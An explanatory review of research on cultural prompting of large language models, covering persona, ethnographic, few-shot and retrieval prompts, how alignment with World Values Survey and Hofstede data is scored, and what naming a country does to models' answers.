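# Cultural prompting beyond one line: ethnographic reasoning, demographic detail, survey examples and retrieval

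## What cultural prompting is and what can be added to it

Cultural prompting means instructing a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to answer as people of a named culture would. The instruction is included with the question and requires no retraining. The simplest version names only a country. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) told models to answer survey questions about values as an average human being born and living in a given country. Other researchers have expanded this instruction by describing the respondent's age and class, asking the model to reason as an ethnographer would, showing it how real people answered other questions, or retrieving records similar to the case at hand. Any of these additions can change the answers, but it is harder to work out why.

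### Why name a country at all

The question of whether more respect for authority would be a good thing has no neutral answer. A model asked this without being given a country still has to choose an answer, and its answers to such questions tend to be close to those from surveys in Western countries. Tao and colleagues found that the answers of five OpenAI models were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) reports that eight newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, were as a group closer to the United States than to any of the other five countries in its test.

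This could affect people who never ask a model about values. Tao and colleagues give the example of someone who drafts emails or posts with a model's help. If the model leans towards interpersonal trust and gender equality, the draft may express more of both than the person would have, and coworkers may see the person as poorly rooted in their own organisation. This is conjecture, because the experiment covered only survey answers, and Tao and colleagues warn that such answers may not predict what a model does in ordinary use.

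Another way to shift the default is to ask in the local language, but Tao and colleagues cite evidence from 14 countries that this does not reliably bring out local values, and it does not distinguish between the many countries that share Arabic or Spanish. It also does not help people who have to write in English at work but still want to sound like themselves. Organisations can also retrain a model on local text, as AI Sweden did for Swedish, but few have the money, while adding a line to a prompt costs almost nothing.

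People write such lines for different purposes. Some want to simulate a survey, a focus group or a product test without recruiting anyone. Seo, Yuan and Bu (2025), in *ValuesRAG*, hope that policymakers could use simulated respondents to predict how a policy will turn out. Others want localisation, which means output that fits the place where the user lives, including plausible personal names in a story. A third group uses country prompts to study what a model associates with, for example, Egyptians or Mexicans.

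These aims lead to different instructions. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between telling a model that its user comes from a country, telling it to answer as a person from that country, and asking it to predict how such a person would answer. The choice should make no difference for a factual question, such as whether a 20-year-old woman in the United States is old enough to drive, but it does for value questions, even when the country stays the same.

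### The survey and the building blocks

To judge whether a prompt works, researchers need to know what people in the country think. Most use the World Values Survey (WVS), whose interviewers ask samples of the population in many countries the same questions about religion, trust, politics, work and family. Its seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022. Seo and colleagues count 97,221 respondents in the data, with 259 questions about values and 31 about the respondent's own circumstances. The survey match is how close a model's answers come to those of the surveyed population. It can be calculated in several ways, producing scores that do not always agree.

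The one-line prompt can be extended in several ways. A persona describes the respondent the model should imitate, usually by age, sex, region, education and class. A value persona instead states the respondent's beliefs, such as distrusting parliament or putting family before work. Few-shot examples are solved cases included in the prompt, which in this field are survey questions with their answers filled in. Retrieval means searching a store of texts or records for those relevant to the question and adding them to the prompt. Chain-of-thought prompting means instructing the model to write out its reasoning before answering.

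### Five prompts for a man from Fayoum

*Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) simulated World Values Survey interviews from Egypt and the United States. It used 303 respondents from each country, matched in pairs by sex, age, education, class and marital status. One prompt describes a married 46-year-old man from Fayoum, Egypt, who completed higher education and places himself in the lower middle class. The question is about how his society is organised, and he can answer that revolutionary action must change it radically, that reforms should improve it gradually, that people must defend it as it stands against subversive forces, or that he doesn't know.

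It is a good test question because his age and schooling do not determine the answer. AlKhamissi and colleagues chose their 30 questions with this in mind, so that answers could differ between cultures. Shortened prompts for this man could read as follows.

| Type of prompt | What goes in before the question and its four options |
|---|---|
| One line | You are an average Egyptian living in Egypt. |
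| With demographics | You are a married man of 46 from Fayoum, Egypt. You have higher education and belong to the lower middle class. |
| With ethnographic reasoning | Insiders and outsiders see a question differently, and origin, income, age and experience all shape an answer. (Then the description of the man.) Reason along these lines in one paragraph, then choose. |
| With survey examples | Religion is important to me. I agree that when a woman works for pay, the children suffer. (Three more completed statements.) |
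| With retrieved context | (The description of the man.) Three survey respondents resemble him. The closest is 44, married, lives in Giza, prays daily and favours slow reform. (Two more summaries.) Infer from them how he would answer. |

The answers in the survey examples and the respondent from Giza are inventions that show the format; they are not Egyptian data.

Even the top row has many versions. In one template from *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), the model takes a public opinion survey as a realistic adult of the country. In another, it predicts how such an adult would answer, and in another it is told to give ordinary real-world judgments instead of ideological statements.

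The survey examples follow *Self-Alignment* (Choenni and Shutova, 2024), which puts five WVS statements, completed with the target country's majority answers, before each test statement. The paper covers 14 countries, but not Egypt. Its statements allow only two answers, so the Fayoum question would need to be simplified, perhaps to whether he agrees that society should change by gradual reform.

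The method in the last row imitates ValuesRAG, Seo and colleagues' system. A language model first writes a one-paragraph summary of each WVS respondent's values. To answer for a new person, the system looks up the 100 respondents whose demographic descriptions are most similar, re-ranks them with another model, and puts the best three summaries into the prompt.

### Information, cue or computation

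If one of the longer prompts brings the model's answer in line with the real man's, the extra text could have supplied any of three quite different things.

It could have supplied information that the model lacked. If the training text contained almost nothing about what people in Fayoum think of reform, telling the model to think like an Egyptian will not supply those facts, so the prompt has to include them. Survey results and retrieved records can provide them.

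It could have supplied a cue to information that the model already had. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered orange, although pumpkins in Japan are mostly green. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green. They then tested seven models on questions such as which of two personal names is likely in the user's country. English questions that opened with "I live in" and the country usually beat local-language questions without that line by more than ten points, and in one case by 68. Putting a single local word, such as the name of a dish, a currency or a city, in front of the local-language question closed most of that gap. Nobody can work out which personal names are common from the name of a dish, so the models must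 have had the knowledge already. These questions have right answers, but the Egyptian public has no single view on revolution, so the results don't show whether cues work as well for values.

A wrong or missing answer is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks cultural knowledge. *The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) compared 26 models with survey responses from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. When a model refused a question, its internal probabilities for the answer options often matched the human responses better than its freely written answer did. More facts about the country would presumably help such a model little, because the problem is a mismatch between what it has encoded and what it writes. Zahraei and colleagues distinguish these cases from ones where the encoded values are themselves inaccurate, and argue that the two need different remedies.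 *The Masked Advantage* (2026), a study of roughly 80 models, attributes many poor answers in local languages to weak command of the language rather than missing cultural knowledge.

The last possibility is that reasoning helps because it adds computation. Each piece of text a model writes becomes input for the next, so a paragraph of reasoning gives it more steps in which to combine the information it has. The cleanest way to test this is to keep the prompt the same and switch on the built-in "thinking" mode that many recent models have. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) did so with three models that imitated individual survey respondents. Accuracy changed by at most two percentage points, although the spread of answers came somewhat closer to the human one, and each prediction took 3 to 21 times as long. *OmniSimulator* (2026) found much the same for models that simulate user behaviour,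 and concluded that they need the right structure of reasoning rather than more of it. If so, a prompt that lays out the steps may help mainly by indicating what is worth considering.

These distinctions show how the rows of the table differ. The demographic details give information about the man but not about his opinions. They can help only if the model already associates being 46, educated and lower middle class in Fayoum with particular views, so they act as a cue to the answer. The ethnographic text consists of general remarks about culture and contains no facts about Egypt. It can work as a cue, through the list of considerations, or as computation, through the paragraph of reasoning.

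Survey examples give the model some information, but Choenni and Shutova write that their method also requires a model that already links values to one another. Five statements about religion and family don't include a view on revolution, so the model has to infer one from the kind of person they suggest. Retrieved summaries work in the same way, except that they may happen to include the respondents' views on the topic of the question.

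The trouble is that studies often add two of these at once. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared their ethnographic prompt with a plain persona prompt on GPT-3.5, and the ethnographic one matched the Egyptian respondents better. It differed from the plain prompt in the framework text and also in the order to reason before answering. There was no run with the reasoning alone, so nobody can tell from this experiment whether the anthropology did anything. (A further difference worked against the new prompt: its answers came from a single response, while the plain prompt had a majority vote over five.)

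ValuesRAG has a similar gap. Seo and colleagues gave their persona baseline the same demographic summaries as the full system, which rules out demographic detail as the source of the gain. But the full system adds both the retrieved summaries and an instruction to work through them step by step. Seo and colleagues ran two ablations (tests that vary or remove one component). One changed the number of summaries and the other left out the demographic text, but neither removed the step-by-step reasoning. Later systems add more components. OG-MAR, by Seo (2026) and nine co-authors, combines WVS value summaries, a map of how values relate to one another, retrieval and several cooperating model instances.

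The parts of the ethnographic template can in principle be tested separately. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) reuses the template with nationality as the only input, dropping the age, class and region that AlKhamissi and colleagues had included. The missing comparison is a prompt that describes the man from Fayoum exactly as before and asks for one paragraph of reasoning, without mentioning insiders, outsiders or cultural relativism. If that prompt did as well as the full template, the template's benefit would come from the reasoning.

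## Choosing the survey, the score and the held-out data

Suppose a researcher ran the missing comparison and gave a model the description of the man from Fayoum twice, once with the full ethnographic template and once with a bare request for a paragraph of reasoning. The result could still depend on which survey supplied the human answers, how the researcher measured closeness to them, and whether the prompt already contained part of the answer. Studies make these choices differently, so a three-point gain in one paper may have no equivalent in another.

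### The human answers

Most studies use wave 7 of the WVS because its files include individual people's answers, from which researchers can compute an average, a spread, or a match with one person. AlKhamissi and colleagues count 1,200 respondents in Egypt and 2,596 in the United States. In the Egyptian sample, a share of 50 percent has a margin of error of about three points either way, so it makes little sense to require a closer match on a single question. The wave 7 interviews ended before most of the tested models existed.

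The Integrated Values Surveys (IVS) combine the WVS with the European Values Study, which asks many of the same questions. They cover more countries, but the data are older. Tao and colleagues took 393,536 responses from 112 countries and territories, collected between 2005 and 2022, and averaged each country's results across all the waves it took part in. One country's figure can therefore mix interviews from more than a decade apart. Five countries dropped out because they had no valid answers to at least one of the ten questions that Tao and colleagues needed. Egypt is one of the five, so this reference can't be used to test whether any prompt helps with the man from Fayoum.

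Some studies instead use a questionnaire by the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede. His framework dates from the early 1980s and describes countries on six dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, describe the current form, the Values Survey Module, as 24 questions with aggregated answers from more than 100 countries, of which 65 had complete data. Aggregated answers can be used to compare country averages, but not how opinion varies within a country. With only about four questions per dimension, one changed answer can also move a country's score considerably.

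All of these surveys also contain questions that make little sense for a program. Wedgwood and colleagues kept 101 WVS questions after removing those about the respondent's own happiness, health and life satisfaction, trust in family, the local neighbourhood, and parties or institutions that exist in only one country. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) kept 143 and reworded some to reduce refusals, for example by replacing "your life" with "human life". This rewording may help the model answer, but the humans in the comparison answered the original question.

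Refusals also make models' scores harder to compare. Under one of Wedgwood and colleagues' prompts, GPT-5.4 gave a usable answer to 96.7 percent of the questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79.0 percent, with refusals most common in Arabic. The two models' average scores therefore cover different sets of questions, and the missing questions are unlikely to be a random sample.

### Matching one respondent

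The most direct test gives the model a real respondent's description and checks whether it picks that respondent's answer. AlKhamissi and colleagues call the share of exact matches the hard score. If $y$ is the answer of person $p$ to question $q$, and $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer, then

$$H = \text{mean}_{q,p}\,\mathbb{1}(\hat{y} = y),$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This treats "agree" and "strongly disagree" as equally wrong for a person who strongly agrees. The soft score gives partial credit on questions with ordered options. For a question with $K$ options,

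$$S = \text{mean}_{q,p}\left(1 - \frac{|\hat{y} - y|}{K - 1}\right).$$

On a four-point question, the soft score gives two thirds of a point for an answer that is one step off. If the options have no order, or the respondent said "don't know", it gives credit only for an exact match.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also removed every case in which the matched Egyptian and American gave the same answer, because such cases can't show whether the model tells the two countries apart. The filter is reasonable, but with English prompts it lowered GPT-3.5's soft score against the Egyptian respondents from 52.69 to 47.08, while the score against the Americans hardly changed (65.26 to 65.95). This widened the gap between the two countries by about half, from 12.6 to 18.9 points, so anyone comparing results across papers needs to know whether each paper used a filter.

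### Matching a population

Anyone who wants to simulate a survey cares less about single people than about the percentages. Let $h_k$ be the share of humans who choose option $k$, and $m_k$ the share of the model's answers that do. Total variation is

$$TV = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |h_k - m_k|,$$

the share of the model's answers that would have to change to reproduce the human percentages. It ignores the order of the options. The normalised Wasserstein distance also counts how far those answers would have to move along the scale:

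$$W = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} |H_k - M_k|,$$

where $H_k$ and $M_k$ are the shares choosing option $k$ or a lower one. Wedgwood and colleagues use $W$ for ordered questions and $TV$ for unordered ones. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$KL = \sum_k h_k \ln\frac{h_k}{m_k},$$

punishes a model heavily for almost never giving an answer that many people give. Some studies swap the roles of $h$ and $m$, which changes the numbers.

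For example, 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of people might choose options 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a four-point question. Model A always picks option 2, while Model B picks the four options 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent of the time.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Closer to the humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer (humans: 2.0) | 2.0 | 1.75 | A |
| Total variation | 0.70 | 0.10 | B |
| Normalised Wasserstein | 0.267 | 0.083 | B |
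| KL divergence | infinite | 0.038 | B |
| Expected hard score | 0.30 | 0.325 | B |
| Expected soft score | 0.733 | 0.660 | A |

B's Wasserstein distance is calculated from the cumulative shares, which are 40, 70 and 90 percent for the human answers and 50, 80 and 95 percent for B. The gaps add up to 0.25, and dividing by the three steps gives 0.083. If A and B were two prompts for the same model, a paper would recommend A if it compared means and B if it compared distributions.

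The last two rows assume that the model can't tell which respondent holds which view. Under that assumption, a model that reproduced the four human percentages exactly would get a hard score of 0.30, no better than A's, and a soft score of 0.64, lower than both models'. The soft score is higher for answers near the middle, so an increase doesn't necessarily mean a more realistic population.

Two scores can also disagree about real models. Libovický compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning, using KL divergence and the mean squared difference between average answers on a scale from 0 to 1. When Qwen 2.5 always gave its most likely output, asking for reasoning made the squared difference for the United States much worse, raising it from 0.082 to 0.199, but slightly improved the KL divergence, from 1.66 to 1.60. For comparison, the squared difference between real populations ranged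 from 0.009 (United States and United Kingdom) to 0.069 (Germany and Iran).

A distribution score also needs a distribution from the model. The 21,008 responses in Wedgwood and colleagues' study amount to one answer per question, country, prompt and model, so every model is in the position of A in the example. There, no single answer can have a distance below 0.267, however well the model knows the country. This minimum is the same for two prompts tested on the same human answers, so it cancels when Wedgwood and colleagues subtract one prompt's distance from the other's, but it still affects the distances themselves.

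Two other scores measure things that all of these miss. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models gave much the same middling answers for every country, which makes them look accurate wherever the real population is also near the middle. Its score therefore weighs a model's error against how far its answers depart from the global average. Libovický's self-correlation distance measures whether a model's answers correlate with each other as people's do, for instance whether those who want a larger role for religion also tend to want mothers to stay at home. The models scored between 1.1 and 2.1, while pairs of human populations scored between 0.64 and 0.95.

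### Ten answers, two coordinates

Political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel's cultural map places each country at a point on two axes. One runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and environmental protection. The other runs from traditional to secular values. Ten survey items determine a country's position: happiness, trust in people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, whether homosexuality is justifiable, whether abortion is justifiable, national pride, an index of political priorities, and an index of what children should learn at home.

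Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, write out the procedure of Tao and colleagues as equations. First, each answer becomes a number, from which one subtracts the survey mean $\mu$ before dividing by the survey's standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Two weighted sums of the ten $z$ values then give two raw scores, $s_1$ and $s_2$. The weights come from a principal component analysis of the human answers, a method that looks for the weighted sums that capture most of the variation between respondents. A rotation then makes each axis depend more clearly on a few of the questions. The coordinates are

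$$X = 1.81\,s_1 + 0.38, \qquad Y = 1.61\,s_2 - 0.01,$$

and the score is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the model's point and the country's:

$$d = \sqrt{(X_m - X_c)^2 + (Y_m - Y_c)^2}.$$

The map is easy to read, but its two axes capture only 39 percent of the variation in the ten answers. A model's errors on the God and abortion questions can cancel out, leaving it at the right point on the map. Because the country's point is an average, the distance to it can't distinguish a country where everyone is moderate from one with two hostile camps, which is also the weakness of the first row of the table. The happiness and petition items are about life experiences the model hasn't had, but dropping them would change the map.

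### Keeping the answer out of the prompt

Unlike a one-line prompt, a prompt with survey examples or retrieved records can leak survey results to the model. Researchers guard against this by holding back some of the data, and their choice of which data to hold back determines what the test can show.

The simplest way to hold out data is to split it by question. Khan and colleagues had a program build a prompt from half of their 180 questions and the human answers to them, then tested the prompt on the other half. This keeps the same question from appearing in both halves, but closely related questions still can. For example, AlKhamissi and colleagues' 30 questions include ones about confidence in the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, the United Nations and the World Health Organization. A prompt that showed Egyptian answers to three of these would nearly reveal the fourth. Holding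 out whole groups of related questions is safer.

Splitting by respondent matters most for retrieval. If the man from Fayoum is in the store, a search for similar people will find him and his answers. Removing his record prevents this, but other Egyptians answered the same question about revolution, and their records may show what most of them said. A system that uses those records can be useful to someone who owns the survey, but its accuracy isn't evidence that the model knows anything about Egypt. The system should also beat a simple rule, such as predicting the most common answer among the most similar respondents.

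Splitting by country tests whether a method would work where no survey exists, which is where people would need it most. This split is essential when someone tunes an instruction's wording against the human data, as Eren and colleagues do with an automatic optimiser. Holding out Jordan after tuning on Egypt and Morocco is a weaker test than holding out the whole region.

Some evidence suggests that success on one topic doesn't carry over to others. Khan and colleagues grouped countries by a few of Hofstede's dimensions and compared these groupings with the one from all six. With only one or two dimensions, agreement was close to chance, for humans as well as models. Agreement rose above 0.8, where 1 is perfect, as they added dimensions, but part of that rise is automatic because the full set contains the smaller ones. None of these splits removes survey results that a model may have read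 in training.

### Wording and option order

AlKhamissi and colleagues didn't have the interviewers' exact wording, so they had ChatGPT write four versions of each question. They measured consistency as

$$C = \frac{n_{\max} - 1}{N - 1},$$

where $N$ is the number of versions and $n_{\max}$ is how often the commonest answer came up. In English, GPT-3.5 scored 84.17 out of 100 and AceGPT, a model with extra training in Arabic, scored 61.84. If three of four versions agree, the score is 67, so AceGPT was on average doing slightly worse than that.

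Some of the inconsistency may come from the questions. One generated version asks whether neighbours of a different race are "not mentioned in your neighborhood", apparently because the survey codes that item as "mentioned" or "not mentioned". Newer models can make similar mistakes. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol an incomplete survey question without its answer options, and got back five rewrites that didn't fit the original options. Its remedy is to include the options in the request and then check that they still fit the rewritten question.

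Changing how a question is presented can matter more than changing the wording. Khan and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other large models by reversing the order of the options or asking for the full text of an answer instead of its number. Answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1), which would look like a success if a cultural prompt had caused it.

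In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of prompt change on the WVS and two other sets of opinion questions. The most common answer accounted for 88.8 percent of responses when they paraphrased the instruction, but only 32.8 percent when they reordered the options. (They don't subtract 1 as AlKhamissi and colleagues do, so their figures are higher for the same behaviour.) A model that always chose the same position on a four-option question would score 25 percent if every option appeared there equally often, so 32.8 is very low. Kamal and colleagues name the model families (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) but not the versions or sizes, so it is hard to say how far this applies to the largest current models.

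A model's size probably affects how much its answers shift when the scale is flipped. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that flipping the scale moved average answers by about 0.20 in a model with 3.5 billion parameters. In contrast, *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian attitudes, found an average change of only 0.03 across its models, and the scores in the two orders correlated at 0.93. But *AuAu* uses a different questionnaire, and its average could hide shifts in opposite directions. According to *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026), a WVS study by Rupprecht and colleagues found that larger models were generally more robust, but all the models still reacted to paraphrases and option order.

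The usual remedy for option-order bias is to reverse the options in half the runs and convert the answers back, which software such as *QSTN* (2025) can automate. This helps with averages more than with distributions. After conversion, a model that always picked the last option would have half its answers at each end of the scale, which might look like the responses of a divided society.

### How many questions a small gain needs

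Asking a model the same question repeatedly reduces the effect of randomness in its output. Libovický found that the squared difference settled after about 100 samples and KL divergence after several hundred, while most earlier studies had used between one and ten. These figures come from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and other models may need fewer or more samples. Repetition does not increase the number of distinct questions, though, and answers to variants of the same question are not independent. Kamal and colleagues used a statistical model that accounts for this dependence.

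Suppose a new prompt improves the score by 0.03 on average, and the improvement varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.15. With $Q$ independent questions, the 95 percent margin of error is about

$$1.96 \times \frac{0.15}{\sqrt{Q}}.$$

That is 0.09 for the ten questions of the cultural map, 0.05 for 30 questions and 0.03 for 100. An 80 percent chance of detecting the gain would require about 200 questions. This number depends heavily on the assumed 0.15, and 30 questions would be enough if it were 0.05. Papers should therefore report how much the gain varied from question to question, as well as its average.

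AlKhamissi and colleagues' ethnographic prompt gained 2.7 points of soft score over the plain persona. With 303 personas and 30 questions, each prompt could produce up to 9,090 answers, but if the gain depends on the choice of questions, the relevant sample size is 30. Eight of the questions concern trust and confidence in institutions or other people. If the gains on those eight correlate at 0.3, they carry as much information as $8/(1 + 7 \times 0.3)$, or about 2.6, independent questions. A fairer margin of error comes from comparing both prompts on the same questions, then repeatedly resampling whole groups of related questions to see how often the gain remains.

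## Starting with one line that names the country

A one-line prompt takes a few seconds to write, so a longer prompt is worth the effort only if it works better. How much the line can change the model's answers depends on what the model says when the prompt names no country.

### Where models start

Tao and colleagues tested five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024: GPT-3, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o. They asked each model the cultural map's ten questions after an opening line that asked it to respond as "an average human being". Because the wording could affect the result, they also tried nine other versions, including "a typical person" and "a world citizen", and averaged the ten resulting points on the map. GPT-3 got only the first version because OpenAI withdrew it too early. GPT-4o ended up 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. All five models leaned towards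 self-expression values, but they differed on the traditional–secular axis, with no trend from older to newer models.

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, found a similar lean in ten models from American, European and Chinese companies. They asked the models 63 questions from the WVS and Hofstede's questionnaire and compared the answers with survey answers from eleven countries. The 2025 preprint, which has the same title, gives correlations for the 23 WVS questions whose answers varied enough between countries. When prompts in eleven languages asked only for the perspective of a human, the models' answers correlated on average at 0.75 with the German survey averages, 0.73 with the American, 0.71 with the Dutch and 0.68 with the Japanese. Brazil came next, at 0.35. Japan is less out of place among the top four than it looks, because its survey answers resemble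 those of the other three countries. The Chinese models showed the same pattern.

Results from Hofstede's questionnaire alone are less consistent. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, James Luther and Donald Brown compared eight models with six countries. Five models were closest to the United States, but Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 were closest to Iran. Tao and colleagues had instead placed GPT-4 near Australia and New Zealand.

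The scoring may explain part of this disagreement. Each Hofstede dimension is a weighted sum of average answers plus a constant, and Rigouts Terryn and Bulté point out that nobody has reported the constants behind the published country scores. They conclude that absolute scores for models and countries are not comparable, and use only correlations. Luther and Brown instead chose constants that put the midpoint of each dimension at 50. Different constants would shift every model's score on that dimension and could change which country is nearest. The map and the WVS questions are therefore better evidence of a Western default, or at least of a default that fits rich countries with fairly liberal values.

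### What naming the country changes

When Tao and colleagues added the country to the opening line, the average distance over 107 countries and territories fell for every model.

| Model | Average distance, no country | Average distance, country named | Countries that came closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
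| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

The last column is a poor guide to the size of the gain. GPT-3 came closer to more countries than GPT-4o did, but its average distance fell by only 0.28, compared with 0.85 for GPT-4o. Even GPT-4o's remaining average distance of 1.57 is large, about the same as the distance between Uruguay and GPT-4o's default position.

Results for individual countries also varied widely around the averages. With GPT-4o, the distance for Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, which is close to a perfect score on this map. For Finland it rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and for Switzerland from 0.45 to 2.48. A country that starts at 0.20 has almost no room to improve, but that doesn't explain why the model moved so far away from it. The problem also affects countries that aren't near the default. Taiwan started at 2.40, about the average, and ended at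 3.94.

Naming a country can also make a model overshoot. Luther and Brown asked each Hofstede question 50 times per model and country, then added up the differences between the model's scores and the country's published scores on the six dimensions. Without a country, GPT-5 scored 14 on power distance, which measures how far people accept unequal authority. When prompted to answer as an average person from Iran, it scored 101. Iran's published score is 58, so the model went from about 44 points too low to about 43 too high. Its total distance from Iran stayed at about 202. Naming the United States moved DeepSeek-V3.1 further from that country, from 52 points to 98, much as naming Finland had done with GPT-4o. Rajesh (2026), in *Prompt and Prejudice*, a Princeton thesis that tested eight models on the cultural map, also found that a shorter distance and a move in the right direction do not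 always go together.

Across all six countries, naming the country reduced the total error for seven of Luther and Brown's eight models. DeepSeek-V3.1's error fell 24 percent, from 1,037 to 792, while GPT-4.1's fell less than 4 percent, from 1,015 to 978. (The paper reports higher percentages for models because it divides by the total after prompting.) Averaged over all models, countries and dimensions, the error fell from 28 points to 25. This modest improvement depends on the same choice of constants.

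Llama 3.1 was the exception, and its total rose from 699 to 962 when the prompt named a country. But its total with no country named was still lower than seven of the eight models' totals with one. Most of its default scores were near the middle of the scale, so they were never very far from any country's scores. Counting only how many models improved would make Llama look like the worst of the eight, although its default was hard to improve on.

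Results also varied by country. Summed over the models, the distance fell by 22 percent for India but rose by 3.5 percent for Iran and 13.6 percent for France. Every model that answered as an average French person gave answers closer to those of the United States than to those of France. Perhaps the models treat France as a generic Western country, or the result might reflect something peculiar to the questionnaire, which is largely about work.

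### Playing an Egyptian or predicting one

All these prompts asked the model to play a part. Wedgwood and colleagues tested whether that is the best instruction, using GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They asked each model 101 WVS questions for 13 country-language pairs: Egypt, Jordan and Morocco in Arabic; Great Britain, Kenya and the United States in English; Argentina, Colombia and Mexico in Spanish; and Canada in French, India in Hindi, Russia in Russian and China in Chinese. The human answers came only from people interviewed in the listed language, so "Canada" here means French-speaking Canadians.

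Each question appeared in four forms. The first was the question alone, in the local language. The second began "I am from Egypt", which describes the user but leaves open whether the model should adapt. The third was a role-play instruction, "Answer as if you are from Egypt." The fourth was a request for a prediction, "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?"

The starting point was the model's answer to the plain question in English. The starting gap is the distance between that answer and the human answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gain is how much of this gap a prompt removed.

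| Model | Starting gap | Gain, language only | Gain, "I am from" | Gain, role-play | Gain, prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.343 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.366 | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.317 | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.312 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

(The starting gaps are those for the prediction prompt. They differ slightly between prompts, from 0.309 to 0.368 over the whole study, because the models left different questions unanswered.)

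Three of the four models did better with the prediction prompt than with the role-play prompt. GPT-5.4's gain rose from 9 percent of the starting gap with role-play to 21 percent with prediction, although both prompts give only the person's country. The prompts therefore differ in the cue, not in information or computation. GPT-5.4 and Gemini did better with prediction in all 13 combinations, and Qwen did in 11. Claude did better with prediction in seven, about what chance would give.

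The gains look small compared with how far the answers moved. Under the prediction prompt, Claude's answers moved by 0.209 from its English default but ended only 0.019 closer to the human answers. GPT-5.4's moved by 0.261 and ended 0.073 closer. Most of the movement therefore went in other directions, overshot the human answers, or was cancelled out by worse answers to other questions. When naming a country changes a model's answers, a user can't assume that they have improved.

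Refusals make the comparison slightly less reliable. Gemini has the largest gain in the table, but its share of usable answers fell from 86.1 percent in role-play to 79.0 percent when predicting, so its lead of 0.002 over GPT-5.4 isn't meaningful. Refusals don't undermine GPT-5.4's own result, because its share of usable answers was almost the same in both forms.

The prompts' wording probably also worked against prediction. Every prompt ended by telling the model, if it was not fully sure, to choose the option that "best matches your view", which is confusing after a request to predict somebody else's answer. A cleaner prompt might widen the difference between the two forms, or create one for Claude.

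### Why one answer cannot reach zero

Each model answered each prompt only once, and a single answer is always some distance from a population whose members disagree. GPT-5.4's remaining distance of 0.270 is therefore not all model error.

This minimum can be calculated from the survey alone by finding the best single option for each question. If, for illustration, it averaged 0.20 over the 101 questions, GPT-5.4 could have reduced its gap by at most 0.143, and a gain of 0.073 would be about half of that. Any realistic value would make the gains more impressive than the raw figures suggest.

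The minimum also raises a doubt about the victory of prediction over role-play. Take the four-point question from before, on which 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of people choose options 1 to 4. A model that always gives the middle answer, option 2, has a distance of 0.267. Now take a model that plays a different, realistic person each time, and so gives each option as often as real people do. A single answer from this model has an expected distance of

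$$0.4 \times 0.333 + 0.3 \times 0.267 + 0.2 \times 0.400 + 0.1 \times 0.667 = 0.360.$$

The faithful actor does worse by 0.093, which is more than any gain in the table. Asking how someone from Egypt would answer may encourage a model to pick the most typical answer, while "as if you are from Egypt" allows for less typical ones.

This preference for typical answers is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because models' answers hardly vary in role-play. When Rigouts Terryn and Bulté ran each prompt 12 times, the most common answer made up 87.5 percent of the replies to English prompts that named the country. Still, the result shows only that prediction is better for finding a country's typical answer, not that it is better for reproducing the spread of opinion.

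### Religion is easier than trust

In the study by Wedgwood and colleagues, the countries whose values differ most visibly from the models' defaults gained most. Jordan had the largest gain from prediction for GPT-5.4, Gemini and Qwen, and Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia also had large gains. For the three Arabic-speaking countries together, GPT-5.4 gained 0.114 and Gemini 0.121. GPT-5.4 gained much less for the United States (0.025), Canada (0.018) and Great Britain (0.010), and Qwen's answers moved away from those of all three. This matches the contrast between Jordan and Finland on the cultural map, though this study used different models and ten times as many questions.

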